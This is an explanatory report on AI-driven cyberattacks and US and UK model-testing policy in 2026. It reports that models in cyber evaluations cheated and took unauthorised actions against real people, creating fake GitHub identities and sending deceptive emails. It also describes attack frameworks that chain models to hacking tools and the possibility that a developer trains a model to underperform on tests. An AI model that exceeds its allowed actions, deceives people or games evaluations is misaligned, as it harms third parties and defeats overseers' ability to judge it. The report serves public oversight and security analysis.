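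Some differences from a real company made the attack easier. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login details, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines had no patches from September or later. But the network also had no forgotten old systems and no employees who might open a phishing email, which made the attack harder, since many real intruders depend on one or the other. Haigh thought Zero Energy might be more secure than many companies' networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilitie* (2026).

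The models also ran without the safeguards that normally block requests for help with hacking. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public model has stricter protections and requires vetting for wider access. This reply addresses who can use the capability today and does not dispute that it exists. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget, better tools or a person steering the model could all improve on them.

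Tests by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for AI developers, also show improvement. Irregular had GPT-6 Astra look for zero-days in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 63% on easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% on hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra therefore still failed most of Irregular's hard challenges, although it won every completed run on AISI's hardest range. Zero Energy is now too easy to separate the newest OpenAI models by whether they succeed, and they differ only in speed and cost.

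### Attacks that have already happened

The first widely discussed case dates from September 2025, when spies used Claude to run a hacking campaign. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*, people reportedly made only the strategic decisions, such as which targets to attack and whether to take data. Some researchers doubt that the campaign was as autonomous or successful as that account suggests. Most of the information came from Anthropic, which could see what Claude did but knew less about what happened to the victims.

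In May 2026 Google described a zero-day that someone had found with AI. Of the observed cases, this is the closest to what Irregular tests. However, one case is not enough to estimate how often attackers find zero-days this way. It is also hard to tell from a finished exploit how much a model contributed and how much a skilled person did.

More evidence came in the autumn from attack frameworks, which official alerts call "agentic offensive frameworks". A framework connects a language model to ordinary hacking tools. The model chooses a step, a tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. Several frameworks began as legitimate products for testing an organisation's own security. One of them, ARTEX, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. Its author withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate.

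On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing framework, since at least August against targets including banks, governments, hospitals and energy companies. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). The FBI also said that ARTEX lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and is especially good at finding neglected systems such as supplier portals. ARTEX has no model of its own, and attackers mostly connected it to DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and, in the FBI's words, showed a "lack of observable guardrails" when a request looked like a security test.

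CISA followed with an alert on 30 November, after responding to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks at civilian federal agencies, at state and local governments and in critical infrastructure. CISA said the frameworks let attackers work faster and attack more organisations, but do not change their techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that the agency did not give the number of incidents or name the federal victims. Without that number, nobody outside CISA can tell whether the frameworks account for a large or small share of attacks on the government.

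The NCSC independently reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Like CISA, it found nothing new in the weaknesses attackers used. Their agreement makes the findings somewhat more credible because the two agencies responded to incidents in different countries.

Press accounts of the FBI warning show how easily attempted break-ins can be reported as successful ones. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that an attack on customers of ConnectWise, a software supplier, had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 other organisations' systems. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) described the same episode as attempted sign-ins. Figures from security companies, collected in iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026), support NDTV Profit's description.

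| Campaign using ARTEX | Targets | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectWise's customers | More than 2,250 organisations | At least 162 compromised |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised |
| South Korean banks | Three banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
| South Korean gang | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen, seven suspects arrested |

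In the ConnectWise case, known break-ins are about 7% of the attempts. The true share may be higher, since "at least 162" counts only what one security company could identify. Accounts of Vapor Panda differ even more. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports about 140 breached targets, and neither outlet explains the difference. The South Korean gang case is the best evidence that frameworks increase scale, because the police have suspects and can examine their computers. Attacking more than 90 organisations is a lot of work for seven people.

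None of this establishes how much AI has added to the total. That would require knowing how many attacks there would have been without it, and the official statistics are of limited help. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026), the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to 31 August 2026. It had to help with 337 of them, down from 429 a year earlier, and classed 80 as nationally significant, down from 204. Unless the NCSC changed how it counts, serious incidents in Britain became rarer in the year Mythos appeared. But that year ended just before the rise the NCSC has seen since September, so next year's figures will be a better guide.

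### Statements that outsiders cannot check

On 22 June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes warned that they expected AI models to overwhelm business and government defences in general, and put the timescale at "not years, it is months". These agencies share intelligence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent assessments would be. Almost six months later, their prediction has partly come true. Haigh wrote in December that it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could on their own break into some share of British company networks. That is a large claim, but it falls well short of what the Five Eyes expected.

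Some official claims can be checked against other evidence. In July the NCSC wrote that parts of an attack that once took weeks could now take minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. This is plausible for single tasks, such as listing an organisation's exposed systems, but it would be wrong for a whole break-in of the kind AISI tested, since GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours.

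Senator Mark Warner's claim that Mythos broke into almost all classified systems would be stronger evidence than any public test if it were literally true. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and receives secret briefings, so he may well know something the public does not. But classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so a model could hardly have reached them unless someone put it there. That suggests an authorised test rather than an attack. The model would then have started from the inside, as the Astra models did on Zero Energy.

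"Broke into" might mean taking control of a whole network or finding a single flaw in it, and "almost all" depends on which systems the testers tried. It also matters whether the systems' defenders were allowed to respond. The public can't check these details because any records of such a test would be classified. The claim is a reason for Congress to ask for the results in a closed session, but it isn't a measurement that can be compared with AISI's.

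Governments also comment on AI's role in particular attacks before investigators have finished. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions detected an intrusion on 26 November and took services offline. Four days later Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the attackers appeared to have used AI tools. The government has not identified the tools, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions against treating the government's assessment as a completed forensic finding. Engadget soon called the incident "an AI-powered hack", leaving out Burnham's qualification. Burnham may be right, but the case should not yet count as an observed AI-enabled attack.

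The NCSC's forecast in its annual report, published on 3 November, is easier to test because it specifies a deadline, a type of attack and a type of victim. The NCSC considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" conventionally means a probability of about 80 to 90%. To confirm the forecast, investigators will still have to show that the malware used AI.

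### Are the old precautions enough?

Some specialists accept most of this evidence but doubt that it calls for a new kind of defence. An older form of their argument, as Sabin once summarised it, was that criminals lacked the money and computing power to build AI tools and that models were not good enough at attacking. Neither claim holds now that free frameworks and cheap models are available.

The current form of the argument is stronger. According to the NCSC's guidance of 24 November, the frameworks mostly succeed through leaked or default passwords, badly configured systems and weak points in the connections between programs, all of which have well-known remedies. An organisation would stop many of the attacks seen so far if it kept a list of what it has exposed to the internet, closed what it does not need and required a second proof of identity at login. Haigh, who is not sceptical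 about the models, agrees that the tools and standards to protect Britain already exist and that only the urgency is new.

Sceptics can also cite the NCSC's finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote-access service. But this is weaker evidence than it appears, because the figure covers how intruders got in and doesn't show how many of them a known precaution would have kept out. The first group, for example, would include attacks that used a zero-day, which no patch would have stopped.

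Slow patching is a weak explanation for this autumn's attacks, although it is the usual one. The NCSC said that attackers were using neither new bugs nor known ones that victims had failed to patch, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. Haigh now wants flaws in internet-facing systems fixed within hours, which many organisations cannot do, and faster patching would not stop an attacker from using a leaked password.

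Slow decisions are a better explanation. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen login details on average eight minutes after the first infection. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert may arrive in seconds, while the decision to switch off an important system "can still take an hour". Defenders could automate these decisions, but a company's own agent might stop the company's work, whereas an attacker loses little if an agent breaks something on the victim's network. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of the NCSC calls it an "inconvenient truth" that automated defence may therefore struggle to keep up.

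Roth also thinks AI changes who gets an attacker's attention. Skilled hackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, so a small firm with an old, unusual system mostly faced crude automated scans. Attackers can spare an AI agent to study that system closely. The FBI's remark about neglected supplier portals fits this view. If Roth is right, the precautions still work, but many organisations that got by without them no longer can.

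Zero Energy is the hardest case for the sceptics to explain, because the network had many of the recommended protections and the two newest models still compromised it every time. The sceptics can answer that a protection was missing, the patches were out of date and nobody was monitoring it. Only a test with a working security team would settle the matter. For now, the sceptics are largely right about the attacks that have happened, most of which seem to rely on cheap models well behind the frontier. It is much less certain that the same precautions would stop the best models.

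### When will anyone be able to download such a model?

The answer depends largely on open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can block requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Once it publishes the parameters, it permanently loses these controls, and users can remove the model's safeguards.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), published in July, puts the gap between leading open-weight and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It compares the release dates of two leading Chinese open-weight models with those of closed models that had similar results. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks, a lag of about four months. On cyber ranges (simulated networks), it matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025,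 a lag of almost seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on short tasks.

The summary is slightly oversimplified. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it came out, so DeepSeek's lag on that range was longer than seven months. AISI has fewer ranges than short tasks and treats results from ranges as weaker evidence, but the lag on ranges matters most because they are closer to a real break-in.

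Attackers also like these models for their price. At advertised prices, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about seventy with V4-Pro. The extra attempts help a great deal against thousands of organisations of which a few are poorly secured, but they don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

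AISI warns that the measured lag does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Early evidence suggests that the jump is hard to copy. NIST's test centre asked Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose parameters were due to be published at the end of July, to write exploits that would take over a target. Kimi K3 succeeded on none of 41 samples, while the most capable models averaged 20. However, it came out less than four months after Mythos Preview, so with a lag of 4 to 7 months it would not be expected to have caught up yet.

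Haigh uses a lag of 4 to 6 months for open-weight models and expects them to match GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills during 2027. Astra was released in September 2026, so that lag implies a date between January and March. AISI measured a lag of almost seven months for GLM-5.2 on cyber ranges, which would move the date to about April. Defenders will have more time if the latest jump takes longer to copy than earlier ones did.

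Some attackers use current commercial models rather than wait for a free copy. The person who attacked the South Korean banks used Anthropic's Claude Code alongside ARTEX. The Vanguard USA reports that in October and early November, decoy systems run by Amazon recorded ARTEX agents stealing the keys that customers use to pay for AI models, then using them to pay for the search for more keys. A thief can use the current model at the victim's expense, but the developer's safeguards still apply, and the developer can cancel the key once it notices the theft.

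## How can a government learn what a model can do before its release?

AISI was able to test the Astra models on Zero Energy because OpenAI agreed. Before release, a model runs only on computers that its developer owns or rents, and neither Britain nor the United States has a general law that lets an agency examine it there. A government therefore has to ask the developer for access or pass a law that requires it. In the spring of 2026, the White House considered requiring access but decided to ask developers for it instead.

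### How a mandatory review became voluntary

Trump began his second term by removing federal constraints on AI. But on 5 May 2026, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that his White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, largely because of Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, officials were considering an executive order that would require a review before release.

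The first version of the order never took effect. It reportedly proposed a mandatory 90-day review, while OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for 14 days. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, an investor who had advised Trump on AI, reportedly lobbied the president before the White House withdrew the draft. These details come from Tech Jacks Solutions, a weak source that relays press reports, and the White House has not confirmed them.

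Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, provides for a review of up to 30 days and lets developers choose whether to take part. Making the review voluntary was probably a bigger concession than shortening it, because a developer that can refuse a review can also bargain over its length.

### What the order provides for

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", in consultation with the White House and NIST. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. Under the text in the Federal Register, the NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could refer to the threshold, to the decision about a particular model, or to both. The order contains no score or definition.

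CISA may have had little to contribute. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted in June that the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days and help them choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, which may itself come weeks before the public release. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could comply by offering three days.

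The order does not define "access". Officials might receive the model's parameters, or only an account for sending it requests. The model's safeguards might be on or off, which matters because a model that refuses to hack for a government tester may still do it for someone who finds a way around the refusal.

Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure. Developers have good reason to want these conditions, because a thief who copied a model's parameters from a government computer would have the whole product. The Congressional Research Service also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. The conditions on use matter because the NSA might want a strong hacking model for its own spying.

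The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines, and Section 3 may not be read as authorising a mandatory licence or permit. Officials can still test the model after release, as any customer could, but its safeguards would be on and attackers might already be using it. However, the government has other ways to put pressure on a developer. The same summer, it made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, so a company may not feel entirely free to refuse.

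### A framework the public cannot read

A White House official told Axios that the voluntary framework was complete by its 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials presented the framework to companies including those three, Meta and Nvidia. The White House does not plan to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed on 10 September that it was still secret, and it appears to have remained so since.

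Outsiders know about the framework mainly from unnamed people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies review the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. They have also encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to fix any problems found.

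Axios reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's staff. If so, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which earlier proposals mostly ignored. But the order mentions insider risk in connection with the government's access, so the limit may apply only to government employees.

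A model can do harm before its release. One of the models behind the July break-in at Hugging Face was unreleased. A test in the last 30 days before launch would come too late to prevent such an incident unless the developer had restricted the model during development.

The framework excludes open-weight models and, according to Axios, states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Officials can then download and test such a model without anyone's permission, but nobody can recall its published parameters. To test it before release, they need an agreement with the developer. Such a test would therefore be more useful for American open-weight models than for closed ones. Chinese developers would be unlikely to join.

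Some open-weight developers do not welcome the exemption. Nolan reports that they are unsure whether they may submit a model at all, and that some fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

According to Nolan, the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, but there appears to be no public list of participants or of the models that officials have tested under it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the NSA has yet designated any model as covered. Some testing had begun earlier. Hale (2026) reported in June, in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, that the White House was urging Meta to submit its models as OpenAI, Google and others did. In *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Semafor expected the framework to resemble these reviews.

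### The older agreements

NIST's test centre, now called CAISI, has had access to some developers' models since 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026, while the White House was still considering a mandatory review. Meta was not among them, although Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American developer was now taking part.

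Under the agreements described in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), the centre can test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, and a task force brings in specialists from other agencies. Some tests can take place in classified facilities. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. So secret testing was already possible before the June order, which mainly changed who is in charge.

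UK AISI also relies on developers' consent. Microsoft, for example, signed agreements with it and the American centre at about the same time, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. The two centres differ mainly in funding and openness. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's.

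| | Order 14409's framework | CAISSI's agreements | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a developer refuse? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time of testing | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Before and after release | Before and after release |
| Capabilities tested | Cyber | Cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber and other serious risks |
| Who judges the result | The NSA's director | NIST's scientists | AISI's scientists |
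| Published results | None known | Few since June 2026 | Many |

Britain's advantage is limited because AISI depends on American companies that could stop cooperating, and it cannot hold back a release, whatever it finds. But when a developer cooperates, other governments and the public often learn something too, as they did from Zero Energy.

### Should the NSA or the standards institute do the testing?

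A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the report, describes a White House fight over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees. The Commerce Department had already removed a description of the new agreements from its website in May without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

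Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June. In a letter published by Senator Budd's office (2026), he asked the White House to let the centre keep testing alongside the NSA and to publish its research where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre, through its reports on Chinese models, had warned American companies about security flaws in DeepSeek. He praised the NSA's expertise and did not ask for it to withdraw.

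There are good reasons to keep some of this work secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well on them, or to do badly and avoid designation. Attackers might learn from detailed results which model to use against which kind of system. The NSA also knows how real intruders work and can build tests from methods it could never describe in public.

But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. If a model fails because officials set up a test badly, an outside specialist could notice the error from a published method, but not from a classified score. Secrecy also withholds results from hospitals and foreign allies that could use them to choose a model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it. It proposes that federally funded research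 centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the evaluations, while the government keeps the final decision.

These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. They would be less independent of the government, since several work mainly for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could still catch technical errors, but they would be less useful as a check if the whole department wanted a particular answer.

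Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, would go further than Budd. She is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put a civilian agency in charge of overseeing frontier models. She told reporters that at such an agency the work "can be seen and questioned".

Officials can avoid most of the conflict between secrecy and publication by keeping the test questions secret and publishing the scores and a general description of the method. AISI did roughly this with Zero Energy, describing the network's defences and the number of successful runs but not the models' route through it. A few results would still have to stay classified, for example if a model had found a flaw in a weapons system.

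The centre has not stopped publishing entirely. In a letter of 13 August to the commerce secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained about blocked reports but also cited an assessment of Kimi K3 that the centre and AISI had published together in July. It found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits. The report exposed no American company's secrets, because Kimi K3 is a Chinese open-weight model.

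Instability at the centre may have done as much damage as the order. The administration removed the centre's director, Collin Burns, in April after four days, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has run the centre since. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House to work under the science adviser and the national cyber director. The Associated Press found in November that staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Some people hope this will bring the centre influence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. Outsiders could judge which was happening if the centre published its results.

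### Ten runs and a threshold

Whoever does the testing, a small number of runs can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of its first 10 runs on The Last Ones, which gives a 95% exact confidence interval of 6.7% to 65.2% for its true success rate. A model at the lower rate would have about a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times in ten, and a model at the upper rate would have about the same chance of succeeding three times or fewer.

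The government's real threshold is secret, so suppose that officials designate a model as covered if it succeeds in at least 5 of 10 runs. They would fail to designate a model with a true success rate of 60% about 17% of the time. They would designate a model with a true rate of 40%, which is weaker than they intended to cover, about 37% of the time. With 100 runs and a threshold of 50 successes, each error would occur less than 3% of the time.

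Testers can afford more runs. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, 100 runs would cost about $17,000, and a tester with enough computing power can do many at once. Creating new tests is harder, because a range like Zero Energy takes months to build. If a model passes every test the government has ready, 30 days will not be enough to build a harder one.

An average success rate may also be the wrong measure if an attacker can keep trying without getting caught. A model that succeeds 7% of the time would have about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. A threshold based on the expected cost of a successful break-in would account for repeated attempts.

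A score is a lower bound on what a model can do, as AISI said of its Zero Energy results. A new attack framework or a better prompt can later improve the model's performance without any change to its parameters, so a model below the threshold in June may be above it in September. CAISSI's older agreements are better on this point because they also allow tests after release, while the access provisions in the June order cover only the period before it.

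A test score may not show how a model achieved it. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only whether an agent had completed its task, such as booking a flight. That check could miss a serious mistake made along the way. In a cyber test, officials need the full record of the model's actions to catch the kind of cheating that AISI found.

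Testing also carries risks. AISI reported that in July, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber evaluations, according to Nolan. The models created fake identities on GitHub and sent deceptive emails. AISI had given them internet access and turned off some safeguards to see what they could do. A government that tests hacking models needs containment as good as any developer's, and should expect to be held responsible if a model acts outside the test.

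### Should testing be compulsory?

On 16 September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute called for independent audits that developers cannot refuse, in a letter to Senate leaders published by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition argues that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University made a similar argument at a Senate hearing in July. EIN Presswire's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* quotes him as calling the scale of the danger "not commensurate with a self-certification voluntary regime".

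Competition strengthens this argument. A developer that skips the review can launch up to a month before a rival that goes through it, so even companies that favour testing have a reason to cut it short. If the law made everyone wait, none of them would fall behind another American company by cooperating.

Defenders of the voluntary system can point out that no major developer is known to have refused the new review. Under voluntary agreements, developers have even handed over versions of their models without safeguards, which they might not do under a mandatory system unless the law specifically required it. Critics can reply that a refusal could easily go unnoticed because there is no public list of participants. Developers may also stop cooperating when a test threatens an important launch, which is when the government most needs their cooperation.

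Speed is a better argument for keeping review voluntary. One stated purpose of the June order is to avoid moves that "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Closed models lead open-weight ones by a few months, and a mandatory 90-day review would use up much of that lead, while a developer in China would not have to wait. The objection is weaker against a 30-day review, particularly if the developer can prepare its launch in the meantime.

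Five Democratic senators argued on 3 August that the present system harms American companies because it is unpredictable. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports their fear that customers will turn to Chinese models if a secret process in Washington can suddenly cut off access to American ones. They want Congress to set public rules. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, they also ask which agencies decide about a model and whether independent experts can take part. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute makes a similar complaint but reaches a different conclusion. According to Nolan, he calls the framework a "de facto licensing regime" and considers it more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach. A statute would address the senators' complaint, but it would satisfy Thierer only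 if it also limited what officials could demand.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to the White House in October. Their priorities, listed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, begin with faster work on federal standards. They also want CAISSI to have the money and expertise to keep up with new models, and want the national laboratories and qualified outsiders to help with testing. These requests are more about the government's ability to test models than about a developer's duty to submit them. Cantwell had called for such a duty a week earlier in her own framework. It would require developers to give testers the access they need and to pass independent audits before releasing covered models,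 according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

The government has to build the capacity to test models before it makes testing mandatory, or at least at the same time. If Congress required every frontier model to pass through a centre with $10 million a year and no permanent director, it would cause either long delays or superficial checks. But funding alone would not give testers access to a model if its developer refused.

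Congress could also require developers to let officials test their models and warn those at risk, while leaving developers to decide when to release them. This would meet part of the objection to licensing, though the government would have no obvious way to act on what it found beyond issuing warnings. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power. It can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can fine a developer that refuses.

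In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) called the bill unlikely to pass because Trump had said existing powers were enough. The senators left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive bill.

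The administration has since relied on September's voluntary accord. The six signatories will hire external auditors and aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA. The auditors may learn a great deal about unreleased models, but the companies will choose and pay them, and the published commitments do not include sharing the auditors' findings with the government.

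## How can a state help get software flaws fixed before attackers use them?

Testing a new model before release can show officials that it is good at finding flaws, but someone still has to fix them. In 2026 models found vulnerabilities much faster than people could confirm them and write and install patches. Until a patch is installed, an attacker who finds the same flaw can exploit it. Governments have tried to help by sorting reports, setting deadlines for their own departments and passing on warnings. They have done less to increase the number of people who fix flaws.

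### More reports than repairs

In Luta Security's July 2026 post *Gold Eagle*, Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for handling vulnerability reports, writes that only 97 of Anthropic's nearly 1,600 valid reports had led to a patch, or about 6%. She adds that Anthropic's public count had stood at 27 since May, but does not explain the difference. Software makers commonly get about 90 days to prepare a patch, so some of the unfixed flaws were probably still within that period.

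Large software companies are fixing more flaws, but this leaves their customers with more patches to install. According to the 23 October edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in a single batch that month and credited AI for the volume. September's batch of nearly 1,000 was already about ten times the normal size. Customers were slow to install patches even before the increase. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) cites a survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in which 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems.

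Suppose the programmers of some widely used software receive 1,000 serious reports a month and can fix 600. The backlog grows by 400 a month and reaches 2,400 after six months. If they handle reports in order of arrival, a new one then waits four months, however dangerous the flaw is.

If 250 of the 1,000 reports are duplicates or false, removing them would slow the backlog's growth to 150 a month. Sorting reports by actual exposure helps more with the dangerous flaws. Suppose 200 of the reports describe flaws that an attacker could reach from the internet and use to do serious damage. The programmers can fix all 200 in the month they arrive and still have time for 400 others. But if the sorting misjudges one in ten of these urgent flaws, 20 a month join a backlog that never clears.

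Installing a patch adds further delay. If attackers have an exploit two days after a patch comes out, an organisation that installs the patch in 7 days is exposed for 5 days, and one that takes 30 days is exposed for 28. To avoid any exposure, an organisation would have to install the patch within two days or block access to the flaw until it does.

iTnews' *Silverstripe patches critical flaws that let attackers take over CMS sites* reports that Australia's cyber security centre had seen most exploitation within two weeks of a patch or advisory, and some within 48 hours. Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before a patch exists. The security firm Mandiant said in March that patches lagged behind exploits by an average of seven days, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), so even a customer who installs every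 patch immediately is exposed for a week on average.

Attackers use only a small share of all flaws. In 2026, Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws by October, while CISA had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Prioritising flaws could therefore save a great deal of work if anyone could predict which ones attackers will use. The catalogue doesn't help with that prediction because it lists flaws only after someone has exploited them.

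### What Congress asked for in May

On 13 May 2026, 35 members of the U.S. House from both parties wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, about this problem. They noted that more than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found with Mythos were still unpatched when it announced the model in April. They made seven requests, and Trump's order of 2 June met some of them.

| Request in the May letter | What the June order did |
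|---|---|
| A plan for handling large numbers of AI-found flaws | Created the clearinghouse |
| A protected list of the software that most other systems depend on | Nothing specific |
| Help for software maintainers and infrastructure operators with finding, testing and installing fixes | Told CISA to make tools and services available to operators, but did not mention maintainers |
| Rules on who may see dangerous findings | Nothing on flaws that intelligence agencies might want |
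| Early access to models for vetted defenders | Voluntary framework |
| A watch for sudden jumps in capability | Classified tests |
| A list of legal barriers, including whether the government may need to patch systems without their owners' consent | Nothing |

The members wanted CISA to lead on vulnerabilities, but the order gave that role to the Treasury. It also provided no new money, although it directed the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could pay for AI tools that detect flaws.

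### Gold Eagle

The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle. Its tasks are to keep participants from scanning the same software twice, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first, and get the patches to those who need them. Companies choose whether to take part. At a hearing the day after Trump signed the order, Senator Mark Warner objected that a voluntary scheme would put banks and national security at risk. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called the order a good balance between innovation and safety (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout*, 2026).

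Reports of flaws come in through VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University runs. Software on the platform compares and ranks the reports and passes them to analysts at the university's CERT Coordination Center, who have handled coordinated disclosure for decades. The analysts can contact whoever maintains the flawed program. A White House official told reporters that engineers from government and industry would also work on fixes, and that models such as Mythos would help find flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

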